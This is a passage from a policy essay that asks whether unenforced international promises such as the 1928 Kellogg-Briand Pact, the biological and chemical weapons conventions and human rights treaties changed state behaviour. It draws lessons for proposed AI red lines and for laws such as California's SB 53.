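The researchers chose the study's jurisdictions for variety, so the sample doesn't represent the world. They left out military and national security rules, and they recorded what the texts require, not whether anyone complies. One author is affiliated with The Future Society, which helps run the Global Call, but the results are not favorable to the campaign.

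### Whether the promises caused the laws

A law passed after a declaration may not have been caused by it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and Newsom's opponents and allies had been arguing over AI safety rules since then. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on May 21, 2024, the day the summit opened. The Seoul commitments therefore can't have started either effort, although they may have influenced SB 53 and the Code of Practice, which came later.

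The company frameworks have a stronger claim to have shaped domestic law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish essentially the document that Anthropic and others had invented. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, though not every developer was reporting enough. But they also credited a report that the governor had commissioned and testimony at legislative hearings. Anthropic (2026) says only that the principles behind the voluntary standards "helped to inform" early AI policy. The company has an interest in claiming influence, so its modest wording is some reason to believe it.

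The frameworks probably affected what the laws say more than whether legislators passed them, much like the pre-Chernobyl guidelines. Legislators could see that companies had published frameworks without serious harm, which made it hard for the industry to argue that a legal duty to publish one would be unworkable.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and issued the commitments jointly. South Korea has since imposed binding legal duties on AI developers. Schwab and colleagues found that it was the only jurisdiction outside the EU with a full set of provisions, including a definition, a computing threshold, and duties to assess and evaluate models. They identified twelve binding provisions in Britain, but none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit. The two countries made the same promise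 but have very different laws, which suggests that domestic politics matters much more than the declaration.

### Whether voluntary texts delay law

Soft law can also impede binding law. In a 2010 article on hard and soft law, Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argued that governments with conflicting interests sometimes use soft law to undermine binding rules they dislike. A government might promote a vague declaration in one forum to weaken a stricter treaty in another. Forests are a discouraging precedent because nonbinding texts have not led to a global treaty. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments that couldn't agree on a forest treaty adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title, and they adopted another nonbinding text in 2007. The Universal Declaration, which some people cite as proof that soft law hardens, is one of the best cases.

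In AI, the clearest danger is that voluntary commitments become the most that the law requires. SB 53 left out SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown controls and instead required companies to publish the sort of policy that many already had. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying weakened SB 53 further. New York then gave up its ban on unreasonably risky models to match California. Without company frameworks to copy, legislators might have insisted on something stricter or passed nothing.

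The frameworks may not have caused the delay. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for whether the model was used in high-risk settings. He did not say that voluntary promises had made the bill unnecessary.

Later events also fit the more hopeful view that a weak law can lead to a stronger one. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recounts that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois in 2025, but that its chief executive now thinks transparency isn't enough and wants independent tests before release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a national framework that builds on the consensus among state safety laws. A national law could extend that consensus to the whole country, but if it also prevented states from going further, it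 could permanently cap requirements at their current level.

### From national law to a treaty

National laws can't settle the rivalry between governments. A fine in California doesn't restrain a laboratory run by a foreign military, and American legislators may hesitate to restrict their own companies if Chinese ones face no similar limits. Several international lawyers therefore want governments to work on binding international rules now, without waiting for national laws to converge. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent.

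In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Each country would need evidence of the other's restraint unless it would hold back regardless of what the other did.

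The laws passed so far provide little evidence of that kind. Under SB 53, large developers send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to California's emergency services office, but the summaries are confidential, so a rival government learns nothing from them.

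## Did outlawing war in 1928 matter without enforcement?

In 1928, fifteen governments promised in the Kellogg-Briand Pact to give up war. They set no penalty for breaking the promise and created no body to judge violations. Eleven years later, most of them were fighting the Second World War, and the pact has since become the standard example of a worthless declaration. But in *The Internationalists* (2017), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that it helped bring wars of conquest close to an end. If they are right, an unenforced prohibition can eventually matter a great deal, even if it fails badly at first.

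### What the signers promised and what they reserved

The Pact is named after Frank Kellogg, the US secretary of state, and Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister. The *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928) lists the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the original parties. The Pact took effect in July 1929, when Japan became the last of the fifteen original parties to deposit its ratification, according to *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928*. Membership eventually reached 63 nations, nearly every independent state at the time.

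The Pact has only two operative articles, which Honest History's *From the archives of war and peace* reproduces. In the first, the parties condemn war as a way to settle international disputes and renounce it "as an instrument of national policy." In the second, they agree to settle all disputes, whatever their origin, only "by pacific means." The preamble adds that a party that goes to war should lose the benefits of the treaty. That freed the other parties from their promise toward an aggressor but didn't oblige them to respond to the aggression. Like the later Biological Weapons Convention, the Pact was legally binding but had no inspectorate.

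Two of the Pact's chief promoters disagreed about whether it should ever be enforced, as the historian Stephen Wertheim points out in Jackson, Gorman and colleagues' *Roundtable XXI-15* (2019), a set of reviews of Hathaway and Shapiro's *The Internationalists* with their reply. James Shotwell, also a historian, saw the Pact as a step toward law backed by the threat of force. Salmon Levinson, the Chicago lawyer who had popularized the idea of outlawing war, thought that using force to uphold the ban would defeat its purpose.

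Governments also kept much of their freedom to act. Before the signing, Kellogg wrote to the other governments that every nation retained its right of self-defense and that each "alone is competent to decide" when self-defense was necessary. Britain reserved its freedom of action in unnamed regions of special interest to it. A US Senate committee recorded its view that the Pact left the Monroe Doctrine intact and did not require the United States to punish a violator. The Senate then approved the treaty by 85 votes to 1. Less than a month later, Congress authorized fifteen new cruisers.

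An early critic in the Virginia Quarterly Review called it "preposterous" to describe the 1928 pact as an unqualified renunciation of war. The self-defense exception was reasonable, since nobody expected a country to submit to invasion. But each government decided for itself what counted as self-defense, so a government that wanted a war needed only a pretext.

### How Japan, Italy and Germany broke it

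On September 18, 1931, Japanese officers set off an explosion on a railway that Japan controlled in Manchuria, in northeastern China, and blamed Chinese soldiers. The Japanese army then seized the whole region. Japan's government called this self-defense and never declared war.

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Kellogg, by then out of office, cited the Pact in response, according to Citizendium's *Treaty providing for the renunciation of war*. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, imposed economic sanctions on Italy under its founding treaty, the Covenant. But the sanctions excluded oil, and the League lifted them in 1936, after Italy had won.

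Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, after SS men had staged a fake Polish attack on a German radio station. By the end of 1941, Ireland was the only one of the 1928 pact's fifteen original signers still at peace.

Governments also made excuses for war before 1928, so the staged attacks don't by themselves show that the Pact made them feel less free to attack. Under the old law, a state that wanted to fight was expected to claim that another state had wronged it. The range of acceptable excuses may have narrowed to self-defense, but the three invasions went ahead.

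### From the right of conquest to the UN Charter

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the rest of international law changed once war was illegal. They don't claim that the Pact stopped anyone in the 1930s. *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, a Gulf News reprint of their *New York Times* article, explains the earlier rules. A state that claimed it had been wronged could lawfully go to war over it. If it won, it lawfully owned the territory it took, however flimsy its complaint. A treaty was valid even if one side had signed it under the threat of invasion. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, and no court could punish a leader for starting a war.

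On their account, these rules all depended on war being lawful, so lawyers and officials had to replace them after 1928, starting with the right of conquest. In January 1932 the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, sent notes to China and Japan refusing to recognize any situation brought about "by means contrary to the covenants and obligations of the Pact of Paris." The League adopted the same policy two months later. Stimson couldn't invoke the League's Covenant against Japan because the United States had never joined the League, but both the United States and Japan had ratified the Pact.

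The refusal was meant to make conquered land less valuable. Hathaway and Shapiro give the examples of a conqueror that can't easily sell seized resources or get mail delivered to the territory. Even so, Japan set up a puppet state in Manchuria and held it until the Soviet army invaded in August 1945.

After the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, the United States refused to recognize the annexation for 51 years and let the three countries' diplomats keep working on American soil. The refusal did not remove the Soviet army, but when Soviet power collapsed in 1991, the three could present themselves as old states regaining their independence, which made it easier for other governments to deal with them.

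Neutrality was the next rule to change. In 1940 Britain needed American weapons, but under the old rules a neutral country couldn't arm one side and refuse the other. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer in England, wrote to the US attorney general, Robert Jackson, that the Pact had removed the legal basis for this impartiality because one side was now acting illegally. Jackson used the argument in a 1941 speech in Havana to defend Lend-Lease, the program that supplied the Allies.

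Jackson was later the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, where the Allies charged German leaders with "crimes against peace." The defendants objected that starting a war had not been a crime when they did it. The judges answered that the Pact had made aggressive war illegal, so people who planned and waged such a war were criminals. The Pact set no penalties, but the judges pointed out that the 1907 Hague Convention on the conduct of war named no crimes or court either, and military courts had punished people for violating it for years. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, was convicted only of conspiracy and crimes against peace, and he spent the rest of his life in prison. According to World History Commons, the Pact was also a legal basis for the Tokyo trials of Japanese leaders.

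The UN Charter of 1945 banned the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence, and gave the Security Council power to order sanctions or military action. Governments had thus added a means of enforcement seventeen years after they first adopted the ban. Hathaway and Shapiro trace a direct line from Stimson's note to the Atlantic Charter, the 1941 statement of war aims in which the United States and Britain renounced territorial gains, and from there to the UN.

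### The figures on conquest

If conquering land no longer brought legal ownership, governments should have had less reason to fight for it. Hathaway and Shapiro tested this using Correlates of War's *Territorial Change, 1816-2014 (v5)* (2015), which covers transfers of territory that involved at least one recognized state. With the help of 18 law students, they went through more than 800 entries and picked out the changes that took place during a military conflict or under a lesser degree of force.

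| | 1816–1928 | After 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| **Conquests per year** | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| **Land conquered per year** | 295,486 km² | 14,950 km² |
| **Average state's chance of losing land to conquest in a given year** | 1.33% | 0.17% |

The average state could expect to suffer a conquest about once every 75 years at the earlier rate, and about once every 590 years at the later rate. The average area taken in a conquest also fell, from about 244,000 square kilometers before 1928, roughly the size of the United Kingdom, to about 57,500 after 1948.

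The years from 1929 to 1948 are harder to classify. Governments conquered territory only slightly less often than before, but other countries treated most of these conquests as illegal, and nearly all were reversed after World War II. The Allies returned Manchuria to China and freed Ethiopia, although Japan and Italy had invaded them years before the war in Europe began. Hathaway and Shapiro consider it significant that the reversals went back to 1928 rather than 1939. The Soviet Union was the main exception, keeping large areas it had taken during the war.

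A historian objected in HNN that it took a world war to get this land back. The winners may have used the Pact to decide which borders to restore, but it didn't give them the power to restore those borders.

### Disputes over the data

The historian Nicholas Mulder accepts that conquest declined but thinks Hathaway and Shapiro put the dividing line between periods in the wrong place. His *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, published in *Humanity*, counts 17 transfers and four exchanges of territory between March 1921, when Poland and Soviet Russia made peace, and April 1928. Only two involved force. The United States annexed a reef in the Pacific, and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic in a five-day revolt that killed fourteen people. These two areas covered about 2,850 square kilometers in total. At the average rate for 1816–1928, there would have been eight conquests in seven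 years, covering about two million square kilometers.

Mulder also notes that imperial powers conquered about 6 million square kilometers in the 1870s, nearly 9 million in the 1880s and over 7 million in the 1890s. If his figures use the same definition as theirs, those three decades account for about two-thirds of the land conquered from 1816 to 1928. The average before the Pact therefore largely reflects the European scramble for colonies, which had ended well before 1928. This seems a serious problem for using the averages to measure the Pact's effect. But conquest returned on a huge scale in the 1930s, so the calm of the 1920s evidently wasn't permanent.

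Others prefer a later starting point. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studies "state death," in which a country loses control of its foreign policy to another, usually by force. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* (2022) reports that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal attributes the drop in conquest to a norm against it, so she agrees with Hathaway and Shapiro that ideas mattered. But she traces that norm to Woodrow Wilson's defense of territorial integrity, a decade before the Pact. She also distinguishes violent state death from conquest of territory. When the United States occupied Afghanistan and Iraq, for example, it overthrew their governments but did not change their borders.

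Dan Altman, another political scientist, raised a more basic problem. As Pezeshk reported in a 2017 blog post, the data on territorial changes leave out failed attempts at conquest. In a 2020 article, Altman counted the failures too. He found that attempts to conquer entire countries had become very rare since 1945, but attempts to take small areas had continued. Governments increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, seized them quickly and hoped the other side wouldn't go to war over them. His book *Taking Territory*, according to Agenda Bookshop, draws on 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and finds that many wars since 1945 began when a government tried this and misjudged how the other side would respond.

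Altman's findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that non-recognition reduced conquest. Other governments can refuse to recognize the seizure of an island as easily as the seizure of a province, so small conquests should have declined too. He concludes that governments have become more reluctant to provoke a war but no more reluctant to change borders. That reluctance is arguably closer to what the signers promised in 1928, since the Pact's two articles mention war but not conquest. However, the reluctance could have many causes besides the Pact.

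### Rival explanations and the authors' replies

In 2017 Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, pointed to several of those causes. Nuclear weapons made war between major powers potentially suicidal. The United States came out of the Second World War far stronger than any rival and protected allies across Europe and Asia. Land also became less valuable compared with industry, skills and trade, which are harder for an invader to seize. Most of these changes, like the UN Charter, came around 1945 or later, so comparing conquest before and after the war can't separate their effects.

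Hathaway and Shapiro accept that nuclear weapons and trade mattered but call these explanations incomplete. They argue that countries use nuclear weapons to deter attacks rather than to take land, and that trade looks more attractive than conquest because conquests no longer "stick." They think that in both cases people have already accepted that might doesn't make right. However, governments may have avoided using nuclear threats to take land because nobody would have believed them. The reply shows that the Pact's idea is compatible with the other causes, but not that the idea came from the Pact.

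They have a better answer to the argument about the falling value of land. If conquest had merely stopped being profitable, foreign governments would have been puzzled when Russia took Crimea in 2014. Instead they were outraged and imposed sanctions for what they called illegal aggression. But this explains why people now consider conquest wrong, not why governments attempt it less.

The political scientist John Mueller puts the turning point earlier, at the First World War. Before 1914, many respected writers in Europe and North America praised war as noble and even healthy, but hardly anyone did afterward. Mueller thinks the Pact put this change of opinion into legal form, and the world would have turned out much the same without it.

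Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the Pact could be a cause without being indispensable, just as Edison invented the light bulb even though someone else would have done so if he hadn't. They concede that governments would very probably have restricted war in some other way without the Pact. Their point about causation is fair, but people deciding whether to spend years negotiating a declaration want to know what would happen without it, and the concession considerably weakens the case that the Pact made a difference in that sense.

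They do claim that the Pact was indispensable in the short term, because nothing else that happened between 1928 and 1932 can explain why Stimson refused to recognize Japan's conquest. But in 1915, after Japan forced a list of demands on China, the US secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, told both governments that Washington would not recognize any agreement that impaired China's territorial integrity. Stimson might therefore have done something similar without the Pact. He would have had more trouble presenting his refusal as a rule for the whole world, though, because Bryan had based his on American treaty rights and policies in China.

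In the same roundtable, the historian Daniel Gorman doubts that the Pact could have ended aggressive war without the Second World War. Hathaway and Shapiro agree, and say they always regarded the Pact as "the beginning of a transformation, not the end."

Some scholars think the signers were mainly protecting their own interests. Britain, France and the United States already had the territory they wanted by 1928, and a ban on conquest would help them keep it. Hathaway accepts much of this. In Gultasli's *A Moment of Peril—and Possibility—to Reimagine the International Legal Order*, a 2026 interview, she says the powers that built the postwar order both believed in the ban and benefited from it. This is the selection effect again, at least for countries satisfied with their borders. Germany, Italy and Japan were less satisfied, and they were the ones the Pact needed to restrain.

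### What Russia's war on Ukraine adds

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the largest attempt at conquest in Europe since 1945. The UN Charter should have protected Ukraine better than the Pact alone could, because the Security Council can enforce it. But Russia has a veto in the Council, so the official means of enforcement were useless. Vladimir Putin claimed self-defense, as the Japanese government had in 1931.

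Other governments responded much more strongly than they had in the 1930s. In October 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to condemn Russia's claimed annexation of four Ukrainian regions. Western governments imposed heavy sanctions, froze Russian assets and sent Ukraine weapons without entering the war. Under the old law of neutrality, arming only one side would have been illegal. The argument that Lauterpacht and Jackson based on the Pact therefore still has practical effects, though the decision to help Ukraine was political.

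None of this made Russia withdraw. Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on November 10 and 11, 2026, and territory remained the main obstacle to a peace deal, according to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026). Meduza's *US proposed Ukraine redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026) reports that American negotiators had recently suggested redrawing the borders of the two Ukrainian regions so that Russia could claim full control of both. If the suggestion appeals to Moscow, formal borders still have some value to a government that has ignored them. But the suggestion also shows the United States, which helped write the ban, looking for a way around it. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be tempted to try conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if governments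 recognize the transfer.

Whether governments enforce the ban also depends on who breaks it. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove its army out within months. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, write that smaller countries generally face real constraints on using force, while major powers have considerable latitude. They cite the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 and China's seizure of reefs in the South China Sea. Governments also sometimes recognize conquests. A study summarized by the Jerusalem Center found that UN bodies condemned fewer than a third of conquests since the Second World War, and that other countries accepted China's takeover of Tibet. The center is an Israeli think tank with an interest in how people view occupied territory, but the study's finding fits Altman's evidence that non-recognition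 deters less than Hathaway and Shapiro suppose.

Hathaway now fears a "reverse norm cascade," in which states abandon a norm one after another, much as they adopted it. She told Gultasli that the American military operation in Venezuela met only a modest response, partly because other governments were afraid of tariffs. According to Lawfare, the greatest danger is the way the United States defended the operation. Countries that broke the ban had usually claimed to be acting legally, but American officials relied more openly on power.

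### Three claims about the Pact

Three claims about what the Pact achieved are easy to confuse: that its words alone restrained governments, that it supplied a rule that others later enforced, and that it did nothing.

The evidence is strongly against the claim that the Pact's words alone restrained states. Three of the most powerful signers broke their promise when they had something to gain, and more than a decade of protests and non-recognition did not return Manchuria to China. Nobody has identified a government that planned an invasion in the 1930s and gave it up because of the Pact, though it may have prevented wars that we don't know about.

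The claim that the Pact did nothing is also hard to defend. In 2017, Pezeshk sensibly suggested looking for officials who used the Pact in making decisions, instead of inferring its influence from the decline in conquest. Stimson, Jackson and the Nuremberg judges all used it this way. They might have reached the same results anyway, and Mueller thinks the Allies would still have tried the Nazi leaders. But without the Pact, the judges would have had much more trouble answering the complaint that they were inventing a crime after the fact.

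The evidence therefore favors the middle claim, that the Pact supplied a rule which others later enforced. There is strong evidence that the Pact affected law, but much weaker evidence that it affected how often countries invade one another. Conquest had begun to decline before 1928, and the decline was interrupted in the 1930s and resumed when several other causes were also at work. The promise was cheap talk in the sense that it gave other governments almost no information about whether Japan or Germany would attack. It became useful later, when people with armies and courts could cite it.

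### How far the comparison with AI holds

For AI, the most encouraging part of this history is that the Nuremberg judges used a treaty that contained no penalties. A government that later wants to punish a developer for crossing a red line will have a better case if the developer had already agreed that crossing it was unacceptable. The red line must be clearly worded, though. The judges could use the treaty because it banned war and Germany had obviously started one, whereas a promise to use armies responsibly would have helped them much less.

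Exceptions need just as much care. Japan and Germany could both claim self-defense because the signers had let each government judge its own case. If governments banned fully autonomous weapons "except where necessary for national defense," each military could approve its own systems.

AI red lines differ from the 1928 pact in other ways. In 1931 everyone could see that Japanese troops had occupied Manchuria, and a League commission still took about a year to report on who was to blame. A forbidden training run might leave no sign that outsiders could see. Non-recognition also has no close equivalent for AI. A conqueror wants other countries to accept its title to the land, so they can withhold that acceptance, but a powerful AI model works just as well for its owner if every other government declares it illegitimate. Countries could refuse to buy the model or anything made with it, which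 might hurt a company, but a military that built one for its own use would lose very little.

It also took seventeen years, and a war that killed about 70 million people, before governments joined the Pact's rule to a means of enforcement. The winners could then undo some of the damage by returning Manchuria and freeing Ethiopia. A ban on social scoring could follow a similar path, because a later government can shut a scoring system down, but a ban on AI systems that escape human control could not if the first serious violation left nobody able to enforce it.

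## What happened under other international promises that were not enforced

The 1928 pact is a single case, and a world war makes its effects hard to isolate. Governments have since made many promises with no inspectors or penalties to enforce them, on subjects from germ weapons to torture. For some of these, researchers have compared countries that made the promise with countries that didn't.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

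Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins they can't justify for peaceful purposes. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The United States gave up very little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, because Richard Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons program in 1969. In private he called the convention a "jackass treaty" and said the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. American compliance is therefore almost no evidence of the treaty's influence.

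The Soviet Union signed too, and then expanded its program enormously. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian drug research. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons and genetically engineered some germs to resist antibiotics.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the real cause but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments understood the size of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

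Russia has kept most of the records closed, so historians know only part of the Soviet leaders' reasoning. Influential biologists had told the leaders that the country was falling behind in genetics and that new weapons would justify the investment. Some former Soviet biologists later gave researchers another reason, saying intelligence officers had suggested to them that the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise be pointless. American counterintelligence may have encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work.

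People who broke a treaty have an obvious motive to say they thought everyone was breaking it. But if their account is right, the lack of inspectors both let the Soviet Union cheat undetected and gave Soviet officials a reason to cheat, because the United States had no way to show that it had really stopped. Two AI developers that can't check on each other could likewise break their promises because each suspects the other of doing so.

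In 1995, negotiators began working on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 they had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. George W. Bush's administration rejected it that July, arguing that it would fail to catch determined violators and would expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets.

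The first objection had some merit, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. But the United States also had secrets to protect. That September, reporters revealed that the country had been running classified biodefense projects, including one to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Some lawyers thought this work came close to breaking the convention. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system.

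Negotiators of AI red lines may face both of the 2001 objections. The same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, and a developer that lets inspectors examine its training methods risks revealing those methods to a competitor.

### A reader's challenge to the Global Call

In 2025, the organizers announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on an AI safety forum and cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate "despite mutual distrust and hostility." A reader pointed to the Soviet biological weapons program and said that, if the history was right, the treaty was a poor example. One organizer replied that they had known about this problem, which was why the Call asks for verification and enforcement. The organizer thought a body able to inspect AI companies would already help a great deal, and offered to see whether they could add a caveat.

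As of mid-2026, the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* still listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success and did not mention that the Soviet Union had violated it. The organizers had, however, added the Chemical Weapons Convention and noted that it "went further" because of its inspectorate.

The organizers are narrowly right that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated and ratified a ban on biological weapons during the Cold War. But the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its bioweapons program, and the treaty had no verification system to detect it. Readers need this history to judge whether an AI agreement would work. Including it would not weaken the organizers' case, because it is a good argument for verification.

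### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit the plants and stockpiles that governments declare. Any member government can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, though none ever has. Some member governments have still seriously violated the treaty.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed or destroyed. In April 2017, a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. That October, investigators from the UN and the treaty's inspectorate blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. The treaty's members suspended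 Syria's voting rights in 2021.

In September 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain identified the suspects as Russian military intelligence officers.

Inspectors evidently find it much easier to count what a government declares than to discover what it hides, but they still made a large difference. They oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile. Investigators took about six months to assign blame for the chemical attack at Khan Shaykhun, while an official admission about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk took thirteen years. Part of that gap comes from the weapons themselves, since an army needs chemicals in bulk but can hide a few vials of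 germs in a freezer.

AI inspectors would also have trouble finding undeclared data centers, and a treaty would need a way to act on what they found. Russia used its veto to protect Syria at the Security Council, and the Soviet Union's own veto would have protected it in the same way.

### "Empty promises" on human rights

Two arms treaties are too few to show a general pattern. Human rights treaties provide more evidence, because nearly every country has joined some of them and they are fairly close to unenforced. In the main UN system, governments report on themselves to committees that can't punish them. Other governments seldom retaliate over abuses, because a state that tortures its own citizens doesn't directly harm its neighbors.

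In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Oona Hathaway, who later defended the 1928 pact, tested whether such treaties improve countries' conduct and got discouraging results. She used nearly forty years of data to rate 166 countries on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics.

Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that hadn't. But richer, more peaceful and more democratic countries tend to treat people better with or without a treaty. Hathaway therefore used statistical models to estimate how each country would behave given its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and record the year before. She then checked whether countries did better than expected after they ratified.

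Hathaway found that ratifying human rights treaties mostly did not improve countries' behavior. Ratifying a worldwide treaty made no reliable difference to fair trials, civil liberties or women's representation. For genocide and torture, ratifying countries did worse than expected in one of the two analyses she ran for each treaty. In another account of her findings, she names Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the countries that ratified the Convention against Torture and still committed horrific abuses.

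Full democracies were a partial exception. They did better than expected after joining the Genocide Convention, the treaty on women's political rights and a protocol that lets individuals complain to a UN committee. But they did worse after joining the Convention against Torture, and most of the good results disappeared when Hathaway included somewhat less democratic countries.

Hathaway's explanation resembles the charge of safety-washing. A government gets credit for ratifying a treaty before anyone knows whether it will comply, and that credit can reduce the pressure on it to make difficult changes. She added that her findings don't prove that treaties make abuses worse. Countries with bad records might be more eager to ratify, or outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

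Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar conclusion about treaties but a more hopeful one about activists. They rated 153 countries from 1976 to 1999 on a five-point scale of how much the government murdered, tortured, imprisoned or "disappeared" people for political reasons. They then compared these ratings with how many of the six main UN human rights treaties the government had ratified and how many international NGOs had members in the country.

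Governments that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, after allowing for their wealth, population, trade, level of democracy and past conduct. Countries with more ties to NGOs were less repressive. These are the estimated chances that an otherwise average government would practice widespread repression, the middle level of the scale:

| | No ties to NGOs | Strong ties to NGOs |
|---|---|---|
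| **Autocracy, no treaties** | 32% | 24% |
| **Autocracy, six treaties** | 46% | 37% |
| **Democracy, no treaties** | 21% | 14% |
| **Democracy, six treaties** | 33% | 26% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises." In their view, governments ratify human rights treaties for show, but the treaties help make human rights a standard that everyone recognizes. Activists can then use that standard against any government, including one that never signed.

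The evidence that treaties make repression worse is weaker than it first appears. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for changes that affected all countries in a given year, the link between treaties and repression was no longer statistically significant, while the link between NGOs and better conduct remained. It is safer to conclude that they found no sign of treaties helping than that treaties do harm. The NGO result doesn't prove cause and effect either, since governments that are becoming less repressive may also let more citizens join foreign organizations.

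### When the monitors become stricter

These studies rely on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose standards may have changed. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that monitors gained access to more information, looked harder for abuses and began to count acts they would once have overlooked.

Suppose a country's police torture 100 people a year in 1980, and monitors hear about 20 of them. By 2000 the police torture 50 people a year, but monitors hear about 40 of them. Reported torture has doubled even though actual torture has halved. If the country ratified the torture convention in 1990, the treaty will seem to have made things worse.

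Fariss dealt with this problem by combining the monitors' ratings with records of specific events, such as mass killings, which scholars revise as new evidence emerges. His model allows the standard behind the ratings to change from year to year. With that adjustment, a record that had seemed flat for 35 years showed improvement. In a follow-up, *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), the link between treaties and conduct also reversed, and countries that had ratified UN human rights treaties tended to treat people better.

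Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's result weakened when they controlled for the year, probably because monitors grew stricter over the same period that governments ratified more treaties. Those two trends would look connected even if neither affected the other. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked a sample of 15 countries and found that reports on torture did not consistently get longer after a country ratified the torture convention. But that check can't detect monitors becoming stricter with every country at once.

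The political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected to Fariss's correction in 2018, arguing that much of the improvement came from the records of mass killing. Governments may be massacring fewer people without torturing fewer prisoners. Even if conduct did improve along with ratification, governments that were already improving may have been more willing to ratify.

Counting incidents is a misleading way to judge AI red lines for the same reason. If developers test their models more thoroughly in 2027 than they did in 2025, they will report more dangerous behavior even if the models have become safer.

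### Courts and people who can use a promise

A treaty can also work in some countries and fail in others, and an average across countries can hide the difference. Simmons (2009) argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that the people most likely to enforce a human rights treaty are the citizens it protects. Once a government has ratified a treaty, its citizens can cite it in court, use it to recruit supporters, or press legislators to take up the subject.

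Citizens need both a reason to make demands and some chance of success. Simmons (2012) explained in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* that people in stable democracies have the means to be heard but already enjoy most of the rights in the treaties. People in stable autocracies have plenty to demand but little hope of getting it, and her example was Tiananmen Square. She therefore expected treaties to matter most in countries between these extremes, where institutions are still changing.

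Her statistics supported this. On average, ratification was associated with greater respect for civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and freedom from torture, especially in that large middle group. She backed them up with detailed histories of campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia.

Japan's experience shows how a weak promise can have an effect. In 1985, the government passed an equal employment law so that it could ratify the UN convention on discrimination against women that year. Under the law, employers only had to "endeavor" to treat women equally in hiring and promotion. Women's groups kept pressing, and in 1997 legislators prohibited discrimination in both. The campaigners were mostly responsible for this change, but the convention gave them a deadline and a standard to cite.

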